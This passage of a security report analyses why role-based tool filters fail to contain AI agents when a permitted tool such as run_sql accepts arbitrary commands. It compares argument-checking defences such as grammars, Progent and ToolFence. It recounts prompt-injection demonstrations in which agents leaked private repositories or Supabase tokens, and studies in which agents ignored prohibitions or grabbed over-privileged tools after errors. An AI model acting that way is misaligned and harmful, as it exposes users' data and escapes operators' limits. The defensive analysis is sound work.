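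Role loading also made ordinary work less reliable. Agents using Skilder passed 198 of 240 trials on four routine support tasks, compared with 229 when every tool was visible. Most of the difference came from Qwen 3.5 and Ministral 3, which often failed to complete the extra steps.

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) measured how often agents disobeyed a prompt restriction, with no filter for comparison. The system prompt gave the agent read-only access and prohibited deletion, but a file-deletion tool remained available, and forged instructions in the agent's memory told it to use the tool. The agent did so in 1.76% of 7,500 trials across 15 models. With different forged instructions and a larger group of models, the rate was 3.68%. Both rates are below Uppala's allowlist rates, but the tasks and models differed, and Uppala's models had to call a tool. Leong's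 figures also need independent confirmation, because the October version of the paper corrects the main claims of the August version and Leong has released no data or code with it.

Even if newer models ignore a clear prohibition in only 2% of hostile trials, an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. An invocation check doesn't have this weakness, because it returns the same result every time.

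### The choice among permitted tools

When a role includes both a narrow tool and a powerful one, the filter doesn't control which one the model uses. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu et al., 2026) studies this choice with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks. Each task comes with six tools that can each complete it, but three have more power than the task needs. For instance, an agent that has to change an employee's manager can go through the personnel system or write directly to the employee database. The first call to each less powerful tool fails with a temporary error, so the benchmark also tests how agents respond to failures.

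The researchers counted how often an agent used a powerful tool while it still had an ordinary one to try. Among 11 models, the rate was below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5, but it reached 64.9% for Qwen3-8B. Errors made this more likely. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only 5 tasks, but it switched to a powerful tool after trying one ordinary tool in 13 tasks and after trying two in 35 tasks. An instruction to use the least privilege necessary reduced the rate, but it became less effective as errors accumulated.

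Perhaps the models couldn't tell which tools were powerful. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested this in October by adding a label to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 9/10". They ran the same tasks on eight models. The labels reduced premature use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, but labels in the same format that gave response times did not reduce it. On most models, however, privilege labels alone mainly delayed the use of powerful tools until the agent had tried all the ordinary ones. Combining labels with an instruction worked better. In the best case, the share of tasks completed without a powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%, which still left almost half the tasks without a safe completion. Parkinson and colleagues recommend labels as an easy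 addition to enforcement, not a replacement for it.

Maria's agent faces this kind of choice because the support role's tool list includes both `look_up_order` and `run_sql`. If the order lookup times out, the agent may well try a SQL query instead, and the role filter will allow it.

### Hidden tools and possible effects

In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) distinguish the tools an agent can invoke from the effects it has authority to cause. They recommend that evaluations examine which unauthorized effects remain possible, as well as what agents do. An agent that behaves well in every trial may still be able to cause serious harm. Uppala, Metere, and Stettler and colleagues do not report any test of role limits in which a permitted tool accepts arbitrary commands.

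At Maria's shop, the discovery filter and the invocation check together guarantee that a support agent will never run `change_price`, but the agent can still change a price by using `run_sql` to write to the products table.

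## Why can one tool that accepts any command undo the filter?

A role filter controls which tools an agent can call. It protects the shop's prices, customer records and money only if no permitted tool can do anything that the role forbids.

### A condition on effects

A little set notation makes this precise. The condition below is an original formalisation and does not come from the literature.

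For a tool t and a credential c, let E(t, c) be the set of all effects that the tool can cause with that credential, over every possible argument. An effect is a change or a disclosure, so reading a customer's address counts as well as changing it. For a role r, let P(r) be the set of effects that the role may cause, and let V(r) be the set of tools that the filter leaves visible and callable. For single calls, the filter keeps the role within its limits only if

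> E(t, c) ⊆ P(r) for every tool t in V(r).

The role filter requires that no argument to any visible tool can cause an effect outside the role. Uppala's proxy makes the weaker guarantee that every tool an agent calls belongs to V(r). Because the requirement covers every possible argument, it can fail even if the model never sends a harmful query.

Operators seldom write down P(r). They usually define a role as a list of tools, so the forbidden effects have to be inferred from the tools they left out. The shop's managers presumably withheld `change_price` to keep support from changing prices at all, not just from using that tool.

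Given the right order number, `look_up_order` can disclose the status and shipping date of any order in the database. Maria's employer lets her see only orders from her own region, so even this narrow tool fails the condition. But the extra access is small and easy to describe, and the server can remove it by checking the order's region when the call arrives.

An agent with `run_sql` can do nearly anything that the database account permits through SQL. The server's code may impose a few limits, such as stopping queries after 30 seconds or returning only the first thousand rows. Otherwise, what the agent can do depends on the account's permissions and hardly at all on the agent's role. If the support, finance and warehouse roles all have `run_sql` and the server uses one account for all of them, they can all do the same things in the database.

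In *MCP Can Be RCE for You and Me*, an article for the Cloud Security Alliance, Mogull (2025) warns that an agent connected to an internal application can run arbitrary commands there, but adds that it "can do no more damage than the user", which holds when the agent acts with the user's own permissions. Maria's agent uses a shared account with far more rights than Maria has, so it can do more damage than she could.

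Hiding more tools doesn't help. Suppose the shop adds 20 database tools and withholds all of them from support. A support agent can still do everything it could do before, because it still has `run_sql`. To satisfy the condition, the operator has to take `run_sql` away from the role, refuse some of its queries or give it a weaker credential.

### Four of the five hidden tools

A support agent that can see `run_sql` can reproduce the effects of four of the five tools the shop withholds, if the shop uses one database account that can read and write every table.

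| Hidden tool | What the agent can do through `run_sql` | Effect regained? |
|---|---|---|
| `update_address` | Change the address in the customer's record | Yes |
| `change_price` | Change the price in the products table | Yes |
| `delete_customer` | Delete the customer's record | Yes |
| `export_customers` | Read the whole customer table | Yes, as query results instead of a file |
| `issue_refund` | Mark an order as refunded without sending any money | No |

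The agent can't issue the refund because the money moves at an outside payment provider, where the database account has no rights. It can still falsify the shop's record of the refund. Finance would then see a refund that never happened, and if the customer later asked for a real one, `issue_refund` might reject the request because the order appears settled.

Even this boundary depends on how the rest of the shop works. If a nightly program pays out every approved refund in the database, it will send real money for a false record, and the count rises to five out of five. An operator therefore can't work out what a database tool can do without knowing which other programs act on the data.

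Counting tools also understates how much more the agent can do. With `run_sql`, it can change every price at once, empty the orders table, or read the payroll if it is in the same database. None of the other nine tools can do any of this. An agent with all eight purpose-specific database tools would have less power over the database than one with only `run_sql`.

The purpose-specific tools may contain business rules too. Suppose `change_price` rejects any price below cost and records who made the change. An agent that writes directly to the products table skips both steps. Rules built into the database, such as a constraint that prices must be positive, still apply, but many businesses keep most of their rules in application code.

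The result depends on which account the server uses to run `run_sql`. With a read-only account, the agent would regain one hidden effect instead of four, because `export_customers` is the only one of the five that changes nothing.

### Forms of generic tool

SQL is only one of the languages that a generic tool may accept.

| Form | What the argument contains | What limits the effects |
|---|---|---|
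| Shell | A command for the operating system | The rights of the account running it, and what that computer can reach |
| SQL | A database query | The rights of the database account |
| Raw HTTP or GraphQL | A request to a web service | The token sent with the request, and the network |
| Cloud command line | A command to a cloud provider | The permissions of the cloud account |
| Code execution | A program | The rights of the process and any sandbox around it |
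| Meta-tool | The name of another tool, with its arguments | What the tools behind it can do |

A shell is often the broadest of these because it can start programs that provide the others. If someone has signed in to a cloud provider's command-line program on the computer, a shell tool can also run cloud commands. A shell tool takes very little code to write. *MCP Tools*, an article by Beretta, Carlock and Pease published by the software company Elastic, gives an example whose body is one line that passes the agent's string to the operating system and returns the output.

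An operator may hope to tell reads from writes in raw web requests by the request's method, since many services use GET to read and DELETE to delete. This generally doesn't work with GraphQL, a query language for web services, because clients commonly send both reads and changes to one address with the same method, and the difference is in the request body.

A server with hundreds of tools may keep its tool list short by offering a meta-tool, such as `call_tool(name, arguments)`. An invocation check that looks only at the outer name will permit `call_tool` without checking the name inside it. If support had this tool in place of `run_sql`, and the server ran any tool named in the call, the agent could call all five hidden tools, including the refund. This case is easier to fix than the others because the server can apply the same role check to the inner name before running the tool.

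Operators can also misjudge which tools are generic. Anthropic published a reference server that was supposed to give agents read-only access to PostgreSQL databases, but Datadog Security Labs found a vulnerability in it that allowed arbitrary SQL statements. An operator who assigned that server to a reporting role based on its description would have underestimated E(t, c).

Automated audits can check more than a tool's description. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents a program that searches a server's code and tool metadata for signs of capabilities such as command execution and file writing. The program can also run the server in a sandbox, send it test inputs and record what it does. The researchers tried both methods on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. Searching the code flagged both Python servers but none of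 the seven written in JavaScript, which the analyser doesn't support. Running the servers flagged all nine. This test can't show how well the method works on ordinary servers, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that matching patterns will flag some harmless code and miss some dangerous code.

### Narrow names with wide arguments

Some tools have names that suggest a narrow purpose but still give broad access. If `read_file(path)` accepts any path, it can disclose every file that the server process can read, perhaps including one with the database password. `fetch_page(url)` can reach whatever the server's network can reach, which may include internal pages that outsiders can't open.

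A tool that writes files can be broader still. If an agent can write to any path, it may be able to alter a program that the computer will run later, which makes the file tool nearly as broad as a shell. A careful developer restricts the arguments a tool accepts. Beretta and colleagues describe a legitimate file server that reads only from directories the user has authorized. They also report that 30% of the public MCP server implementations researchers tested in March 2025 allowed unrestricted URL fetching.

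Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, found a similar mismatch in a widely used plugin for publishing blog posts. Its code could start other programs and copy files without restriction, which they classed as a privilege escalation risk. An administrator assigning tools to roles would probably treat it as a blogging tool and give it to marketing.

The schema doesn't distinguish a tool that accepts any command from one that takes a path or a web address, because all three inputs are strings. The risk depends on how much the tool's effects vary with the string.

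A tool can also satisfy the role condition and still do something its user never wanted. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, describe a user who asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill. An attacker's text leads the agent to pay a different account. The tool and the amount are unchanged, so a check on the tool's name passes. If the user's role may pay any account, P(r) contains both payments, so the role condition also holds. The request was narrower than the role, but a role filter has no information about the request.

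### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden effect

The condition applies to single calls, but an agent can make many. Even if the shop removes `run_sql` from the support role, the agent still has `list_tickets`. If each ticket includes a customer number, the agent can pass those numbers one by one to `look_up_customer` and collect the record of everyone who has ever opened a ticket. That may be most of what `export_customers` would have returned. For 40,000 customers at one call per second, this takes about 11 hours. Support staff are allowed to read any of those records, but the managers never meant them to have all of them at once.

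Permitted calls can also combine into a forbidden disclosure when one tool's output becomes another tool's argument. Suppose customers can read the notes on their own tickets. An agent in the support role could look up one customer's address and put it in a note on another customer's ticket. The role allows both reading addresses and writing notes, so each call is permitted, but together they reveal the address to the wrong customer. A rule that checks only the second call can't easily detect this, because the note is ordinary text and the rule has no record of its source.

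Beretta and colleagues describe a demonstration of this by the security company Invariant Labs. A developer had connected an agent to a GitHub account with public and private repositories. An attacker wrote instructions in an issue, a kind of public comment, on a public repository. When the developer asked the agent to check the open issues, it followed the instructions, collected material from the private repositories and published it in a proposed change to the public one. Reading an issue, reading a file and proposing a change are named operations with limited purposes. The agent could leak the material without a shell because it had permission to do all three across both sets of repositories.

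*Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) analyses this pattern on a larger scale. It divides the attack into three steps, which are taking in hostile text, collecting private data and disclosing that data to someone outside. By its count, 27.2% of MCP servers exposed at least one tool that an attacker could exploit in this way, and nearly every category of server contained tools for all three steps. These findings describe the opportunity for attacks and don't measure how many occurred.

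Servers for email and other communication, which are built to send messages to outsiders, ranked highest for disclosure. Servers that execute commands contributed to both collection and disclosure. An attacker who would otherwise need one tool to read data and another to send it may be able to do both with one shell.

So removing every generic tool doesn't guarantee that the role's limits hold. But an operator can go through the combinations of four narrow tools, which is impossible with every program a shell might run.

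### What a gateway can read in a call to `execute_sql`

In the Model Context Protocol's example of a call to `execute_sql`, a generic tool, the client asks a database in the `us-west1` region for every row of a table of users. The headers give only the content type, protocol version, method, tool name and region. The query is in the body, so the headers would be the same if it deleted all the users, and a gateway that reads only headers can't tell a read from a deletion.

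The region header is for routing. According to the Model Context Protocol's proposal for the headers, a load balancer choosing between a cluster in Oregon and one in Belgium would need to decrypt the request and parse the whole body to find the region if the header were missing. Anyone who also uses the region to grant access must check it against the authenticated user's permissions.

Headers do support some useful policies. In *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28*, Körbächer (2026) gives the example of a security team that wants to limit each customer organization to ten `execute_sql` calls per minute and block all calls from test machines to one region. Gateways can now enforce both rules from headers, which Körbächer says most teams previously found impractical. But the rules limit only how often and where the tool runs, not which SQL it executes, so an agent can comply with both and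 still empty a table in one call.

The specification allows any string argument to be copied into a header, so a developer could also mark the query for copying. This would be a poor choice because load balancers, proxies and logging systems could then read the query, including any customer data in it, and some web servers reject headers longer than about 8,000 bytes. The proposal advises developers to use such headers only for arguments that clearly benefit the network infrastructure.

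Giving the gateway the query would not solve the problem either. Whether the gateway receives the SQL statement in a header or extracts it from the body, it must still work out what the database will do with the statement, which is much harder than comparing a tool name with a list.

### The Supabase demonstration

Supabase hosts PostgreSQL databases and publishes an MCP server for them. In mid-2025, the security firm General Analysis showed how a message from an outsider could cause an agent using that server to disclose a private table. Willison (2025) quotes the firm's description of the set-up in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, and Supabase responded in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025).

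In the scenario, customers send support tickets that are stored in a Supabase database. A developer asks the agent in Cursor, an AI code editor, to list the latest tickets. The agent reaches the database through Supabase's server with a credential called `service_role`. This credential bypasses row-level security, the rules that control which rows each user may read or change.

One ticket contains an attacker's instructions. The agent follows them and reads a private table of integration tokens, the keys that connect the company's systems to other services. It then writes the table's contents into the ticket conversation, where the attacker can see them.

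Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* compares the permissions of the customer, a human support worker, and the agent. The customer could create only their own tickets and messages. The support worker could read and answer tickets but had no access to the sensitive tables. The agent was reading tickets, as a support worker would, but its credential let it run any SQL on any table. Pomerium sells a gateway and so has an interest in the subject, but its comparison agrees with the description that Willison quotes.

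Supabase disputed part of this account, writing that row-level security remains fully enforced and that MCP does not bypass it. But it acknowledged that the server may operate with higher privileges and did so in this case. The two accounts are compatible because the database's rules exempt the `service_role` credential. The database applied those rules correctly, so it treated every query in the attack as authorized.

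General Analysis showed that the attack was possible but did not report an actual theft. In September 2025, Supabase said that no customer had reported a data leak through MCP. The published description of the demonstration doesn't include a role filter, so the attack didn't defeat one. However, a filter that left the SQL tool visible would not have stopped the attack. Supabase's server has a setting that restricts which groups of tools an agent can use, but any group that included SQL with `service_role` would still have given the agent access to the token table.

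According to Willison, most attacks of this type require the user to have connected several MCP servers, with one supplying private data and another a way to send it out. Here a single server supplied everything the attack needed. He pointed out that Supabase's read-only mode would have stopped the agent from writing to the ticket, which was how the attacker got the data back. He still considered a read-only connection an enormous risk, and Supabase agreed that prompt injection remains the main concern in that mode. A read-only credential removes changes from E(t, c) but leaves the disclosures, and the agent may have another tool that can send out what it has read.

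### How common are such tools?

No published count appears to measure how often a role-filtered agent has a generic tool. The available studies count related things.

Li, Li and colleagues collected 2,562 MCP servers from MCP Market, an online directory, and searched their code for calls to sensitive programming interfaces. They found calls to network interfaces in 1,438 servers (56%), system interfaces in 1,237 (48%) and file interfaces in 613 (24%). System interfaces include those that start other programs, which is how a shell tool works.

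The 48% is evidence that many servers have code capable of powerful operations, but not that half of all servers offer a shell. It doesn't measure how much of that power an agent can direct through an argument. The system category would include a server that always starts the same image converter, with no choice for the agent, as well as one that runs any command. It might not include a server with a `run_sql` tool, because a program can query a database without starting another program.

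Other studies have looked for command injection, a flaw that lets data in an argument run as a command and so accidentally turns a purpose-specific tool into a generic one. Beretta and colleagues report that 43% of the implementations tested in March 2025 had such flaws. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found command injection in 38 of the 414 servers (9%) that it audited in July 2026. The lower rate may reflect better code, but it could equally come from how the servers were chosen or tested. The second sample included only internet-facing servers, which came and went quickly. Of 464 that the researchers had confirmed in one measurement, 193 were missing at the next, within three days.

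These figures may combine unintended flaws with intended behavior. Beretta and colleagues' example of command injection is the one-line shell tool, whose stated purpose is to execute a shell command. Fixing the code that handles its argument would not limit what the tool can run, because its developer built it to run whatever it receives.

The most recent large sample is from *When Neither Side Confirms* (November 2026), in which Yao, Yang and colleagues examined 1,000 code repositories from the official MCP registry. They call a tool destructive if some call to it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. Like E(t, c), this definition depends on what a tool could do given some argument, not on its typical use. They estimate that 90% of destructive tools run without any confirmation step on the server (95% confidence interval 82–95%).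 The paper doesn't separate tools that run arbitrary commands from those that, for example, delete one file, so it doesn't provide the missing count either.

Yao and colleagues first used a program that flagged possibly destructive tools by their verbs, annotations, descriptions and confirmation code. In 40 repositories where they listed every tool, the program missed 83% of the destructive ones, which is a reason to distrust counts based on keywords. An administrator who decides which tools are safe for a role by skimming their names and descriptions may make similar mistakes.

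Registries and directories are also limited because they show which tools exist, but not which roles may use a tool or which credential it runs with. Each operator decides those. A SQL tool connected to a database of test data may be harmless in every role, but the same code running with the account for Maria's shop lets support change prices.

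## Can a command be checked before it runs?

Maria's shop could leave `run_sql` on the support role's list and refuse the queries that support shouldn't run. A rule that permits or refuses a call according to the values of its arguments is an argument policy. Suppose such a policy accepts only a set A of queries, and let E(t, c, A) be the effects that the tool can cause with those queries alone. The condition from the previous section then becomes

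> E(run_sql, c, A) ⊆ P(support).

The database account still has all its rights, but the operator can make A as small as necessary. The hard part is deciding from the text of a query whether it belongs in A.

### Four policies for one query

Maria asks whether order 10482 has shipped. `look_up_order` times out, so the agent tries SQL:

```sql
SELECT status, shipped_on FROM orders
WHERE order_id = 10482 AND region = 'north'
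```

Maria works in the north region, so a good policy should let this query run.

The weakest kind of argument policy matches text. The server searches the query for words such as `UPDATE`, `DELETE` and `DROP`, and refuses the query if it finds one. Maria's query passes, but so does a query for every customer's address, because reading data requires none of those words. The rule also refuses some harmless queries, such as Maria's search for tickets in which customers wrote "please delete my account", even though the database treats "delete" there only as text to search for.

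A parser, which breaks a text into its grammatical parts, can tell these two uses of "delete" apart. It also lets the operator reverse the rule and permit only queries of a known form. Here is a small grammar for order queries, in which braces mark a part that may repeat:

```
query   = "SELECT" columns "FROM orders WHERE order_id =" number
          "AND region =" region
columns = column { "," column }
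column  = "order_id" | "status" | "shipped_on"
number  = digit digit digit digit digit
region  = "'north'" | "'south'" | "'east'" | "'west'"
```

The server accepts Maria's query and refuses any that doesn't match the allowed form, including any that changes data or reads another table. But the staff have `run_sql` for reports, and it now does little more than `look_up_order`. To support reports, the operator would have to add a form for each kind, such as a count of orders by status between two dates, and check that each form stays within the role's permissions.

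*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a working gate of this kind for supercomputers, where agents start jobs through shell commands. A parser splits each line into simple commands, and the gate examines all of them, including any inside a script that the line submits. The site's policy lists the programs that agents may launch and caps the number of machines and the running time. The gate allows or refuses each command without editing it, and gives a reason code.

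The shop's grammar gives everyone the same answer. A policy engine can take the caller into account as well. It is a program that receives facts about a request and applies rules that administrators keep outside the tool's code. Open Policy Agent (OPA) and Cedar are two open-source examples. In Cedar's language, the shop could write:

```
permit (
  principal in Role::"support",
  action == Action::"call_tool",
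  resource == Tool::"run_sql"
) when {
  context.agent == "support-assistant" &&
  context.statement == "select" &&
  context.table == "orders" &&
  context.region == principal.region
};
```

The principal is Maria, so the rule applies to the combination of user, agent, tool and arguments. A query for the south region fits the grammar, but this rule denies it when Maria's agent sends it. Cedar doesn't parse SQL, so the server's own parser has to extract the statement type, the table and the region. If it gets one of them wrong, the policy engine will use the wrong value.

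The narrowest policy binds an argument to a value that the task has already established. Maria named order 10482, so for this request the agent may look up only that order. Suppose a customer's delivery note contains an instruction to look up order 10517, which is also in the north region. Maria may see that order, so the first three policies allow the query. The binding blocks it because the order number came from the note. Enforcing this policy requires access to Maria's request. A tool server normally receives only the calls, so the check usually has to run in the client or get the request from it.

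In this table, each policy is applied on top of those to its left.

| Query | Text matching | Grammar | Policy engine | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria's query as written | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| A change to a price | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Every customer's address | Runs | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| The same query for the south region | Runs | Runs | Refused | Refused |
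| Another order from the north region | Runs | Runs | Runs | Refused |

### Permitting a small language or screening a large one

If the operator overlooks a kind of query, a grammar of allowed queries blocks it, but a list of dangerous words lets it run. The grammar applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults to a command's arguments.

A grammar can also be sound, meaning that every query it accepts stays within the role. For the order grammar, the argument takes one sentence: each accepted query reads at most three columns of one table, for one order. It assumes that `orders` is an ordinary table, which the operator can check. (The grammar alone doesn't enforce Maria's region, so it needs the policy engine for that.)

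No checker can correctly classify every program in a full programming language as harmful or harmless. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Under the theorem, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given behavior, if some programs have that behavior and others don't. For example, if a checker could always tell whether a program ever deletes a customer, it could also tell whether any program that doesn't touch the customer table finishes. We would add a last line that deletes a customer, and the new program would delete a customer exactly when the original finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can tell whether every such program finishes.

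The theorem means that no checker can permit every harmless program and refuse every harmful one. A checker can still be right about most commands, and it can refuse every harmful one if it refuses everything it doesn't understand. The theorem applies only to languages in which one can write any program, such as shell languages. It doesn't cover a simple `SELECT` from one table, but many databases let a query call stored functions, which may contain arbitrary code.

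A checker often lacks the information it needs. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a paper on approving the commands of coding agents, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile. The agent proposes the same command, `make clean && make`, in two workspaces. What the command does depends on instructions stored in each workspace, which don't appear in the command's text. The system in the paper therefore takes a snapshot of a container, runs each proposed command there once, and traces the system calls before the agent sees any result. This lets the system observe what the command does instead of predicting it, but the container has to keep the trial run from doing harm elsewhere.

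The checker and the interpreter must also parse the text in the same way. If the server parses a query differently from the database, the server may approve one action and the database may perform another. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classified 470 security advisories for OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, and traced the weaknesses of its command allowlist to the assumption that software can identify a command from its text alone. The component that contains the allowlist accounted for 77 of the advisories.

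*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) proposes that a command should run without user approval only if a strict parser interprets every character exactly as every supported shell would. A second, more permissive parser checks for reasons to refuse the command. If the strict parser fails on a command that no rule refuses, the harness (the software around a model that runs its commands) asks the user. The harness described in the paper doesn't yet satisfy the proposed approval rule, and the rule leads to more approval requests for odd but harmless commands.

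For a grammar as small as the shop's, a simpler solution is for the server to parse the agent's text, discard it, and write a new query from the parts it recognised. The database then receives only text that the server wrote.

*CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a program that screens individual shell commands when the command language can't be restricted. The program puts each command into a standard form, parses it, and scores it on what it does, which files it touches and whether it matches known risky patterns. It allows commands with low scores and refuses those with high scores, and a language model may judge those in between. The program refused 0.91% of harmless commands. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful commands caught with the share of refusals that were correct, was 85.64%, compared with 72.62% for the best of the simpler rule-based programs.

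If the balanced test set had equal numbers of harmful and harmless commands, those figures imply that CARE caught about 76% of the harmful ones. This could prevent many accidents with little downside, but a role limit that lets through nearly one harmful command in four is weak. Liu and colleagues describe CARE as a complement to sandboxing, not a replacement for it.

### Progent: rules for each task

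The shop's policies stay the same from one request to the next. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a new policy for each task, and ordinary code enforces it. A policy is a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and may set conditions on the arguments, such as a comparison with a number, membership in a list or a match with a regular expression (a pattern for text). Forbidding rules take precedence, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. By default, it then sends the agent an explanation and suggests trying other tools or arguments.

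In Progent's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. One task on the list is to post a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack, so the language model proposes rules that let the agent read 20 emails and post to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the posting rule to that recipient. One of the 20 emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule allows `send_email`, so Progent blocks the call.

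But the model that updates the policy has read the hostile email too, and might add a rule for `send_email`. Progent guards against this by comparing each proposed policy P′ with the current policy P. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, the update takes effect automatically only if

> A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true, checks all possible arguments to see whether an update would allow a new call. If it would, the update needs approval from a person or a preset rule. On one benchmark, only 6% of updates needed approval.

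This guarantee limits the calls an agent can make, but one permitted call to a generic tool can cause many effects. If the policy allows `run_sql` with any query, then every query is in A(P), and the solver has nothing to reject. Progent's regular expressions could describe the shop's small grammar, but they can't parse SQL in general because SQL allows queries nested inside queries.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks, using GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. AgentDojo simulates banking, Slack, travel and office work, with hostile instructions planted in the data. Agent Security Bench (ASB) covers ten other agent scenarios. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The researchers report that agents did their ordinary tasks about as well with Progent as without it.

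These tests simulated a careless user by approving every request to expand a policy. The solver's guarantee therefore contributed nothing to the main results, which depended on GPT-4o writing good policies. Most of the benefit on AgentDojo came from the first policy, which the model writes before it reads any untrusted data. That policy alone reduced the attack success rate to 2.5%.

AgentDojo's tools are mostly named operations such as `send_money`, and the results for the two benchmarks don't separate out generic tools. An earlier version of the paper includes a test closer to the shop's problem, in which an agent for electronic health records ran under a policy that forbade `SQLInterpreter`, a tool that executes arbitrary SQL, and a tool for deleting databases. No attack succeeded, and the agent did only slightly worse on ordinary tasks. But the policy blocked the SQL tool entirely, as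 a role filter would, and did not check individual queries.

### ToolFence: values from a known source

Li and colleagues designed ToolFence to check where the value of each sensitive argument came from. The earlier example, in which an attacker tries to have a bill for $100 paid into a different account, comes from their work.

Before the agent reads any outside material, a language model turns the user's request into a set of permissions. Each permission specifies a tool, the kind of effect, usually a maximum number of uses, and one of three rules for each argument. An attested value must match the user's request or a trusted record. A derived value must come from a particular field in the output of a particular tool. The agent may choose a free value, because it carries no authority. For the bill, $100 is attested and the recipient is derived from the bill file.

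A deterministic monitor then checks every call against these permissions and the current stage of the task. If the agent needs a step that the plan left out, a separate language model can grant another permission, but a tool's output cannot grant one directly.

This works well for `look_up_order`, because Maria's message contains the order number. It works less well for `run_sql`, because the agent writes the whole query as a single argument, which usually won't appear in Maria's message or another tool's output. If ToolFence treats the query as free, the agent can run any query. If ToolFence treats it as sensitive, it should refuse the query, because its instructions for granting permissions rule out values that the agent generated. Binding the order number inside the query would require an SQL parser, which brings back the problems of parsing.

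The researchers tested ToolFence on four benchmarks. These are the results for agents based on the model Qwen3-max, without and then with ToolFence:

| Benchmark | Form of attack | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Instructions in data | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 64.3% | 55.2% → 62.1% |
| ASB | Instructions in data and in stored memory | 40.2% → 4.2% | 71.5% → 67.2% | 46.3% → 48.4% |
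| MCPTox | Instructions in tool descriptions | 38.1% → 6.1% | 67.2% → 65.4% | 43.4% → 56.2% |
| AgentLAB | Instructions spread over many steps | 76.3% → 29.4% | 62.4% → 61.1% | 35.1% → 50.3% |

The best evidence for checking arguments comes from tests that removed one part of ToolFence at a time. With Llama 3.3 70B on ASB, turning off the checks on values while keeping those on tools and effects raised attack success from 5.1% to 24.0%. The share of tasks completed under attack hardly changed, going from 44.3% to 45.0%.

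Another defence asks the model to choose the tools relevant to a task and hides the rest. On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, this reduced attack success to 1.5%, but the agent completed only 48.3% of ordinary tasks. It was also weaker against attacks that kept the right tool and changed an argument.

ToolFence did worst on AgentLAB, where attackers plant false information in several records until the harmful step looks necessary for the job. The reviewing model sometimes granted permissions that were too broad. In a separate test with 285 unauthorized calls, ToolFence allowed five. All five came from a task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's, and checking the source of a value doesn't help if an attacker has misled the user.

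Li and colleagues don't report separate results for generic tools. Some of the 353 tools in MCPTox, which come from 45 real servers, may accept arbitrary commands, but the overall figure doesn't show how ToolFence handled those tools.

### ToolGuardian: rules about combinations

Some forbidden effects require several calls, each of which is permitted. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) addresses this with rules about facts such as "this tool can reach the network" and "the agent has already read sensitive data". It uses answer set programming, in which a solver works out what follows from a list of facts and rules. One sample rule rejects any tool that can both run shell commands and access the network. Such a rule can be applied without interpreting the command, because it depends on what the tool can do.

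In a small evaluation, ToolGuardian had to decide which of 16 tools to admit, half of them malicious versions of real ones. Its accuracy was 88% and its F1 score for refusals was 0.86, which together imply that it caught six of the eight malicious tools and rejected no good ones. With evidence from the tools' source code, it found more risks but also blocked more harmless tools with broad capabilities. ToolGuardian, a conventional scoring program and a language model with the same facts all classified the 20 runtime scenarios correctly, so the scenarios were too easy to show whether ToolGuardian's logical rules work better.

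### Who writes the policies?

A good grammar for the shop's reports requires someone who understands both SQL and the support team's work, and who will update it when a table changes. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand. Progent's tools check for type errors and overlapping conditions, but a rule can pass both checks and still permit too much.

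Language models can write the policies, with mixed results. In the earlier version of the Progent paper, GPT-4o's policies left an attack success rate of 7.3% on ASB, while developers' policies that allowed only trusted tools reduced it to zero. Weaker models were worse at revising policies during a task. With o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, for example, attacks succeeded substantially more often with policy updates on than off. These models are all old, and newer ones may well write better policies.

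*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* rejects using a language model to judge each command, because an auditor should be able to reproduce every decision from the policy and the command, and because an attacker who has manipulated the agent into issuing a command might also manipulate the judge into approving it.

Strict policies also stop useful work. When Li and colleagues prevented ToolFence from granting permissions during a task, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, which was worse than the 40.1% with no defence. Attack success barely changed. However, an agent can still complete a task after a refusal. In the health-records test, after Progent blocked the deletion tool, the agent rewrote its code and did the job correctly.

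Applying a policy takes very little time, and most of the added delay comes from writing one. The earlier Progent paper reports an average of 13.25 seconds per task. The agent itself took 4.50 seconds, the language model's work on the policy took 8.75 seconds, and the rule checker took 0.002 seconds. A shop with one fixed policy for support would avoid nearly all of the added delay.

### Raw commands on an approval screen

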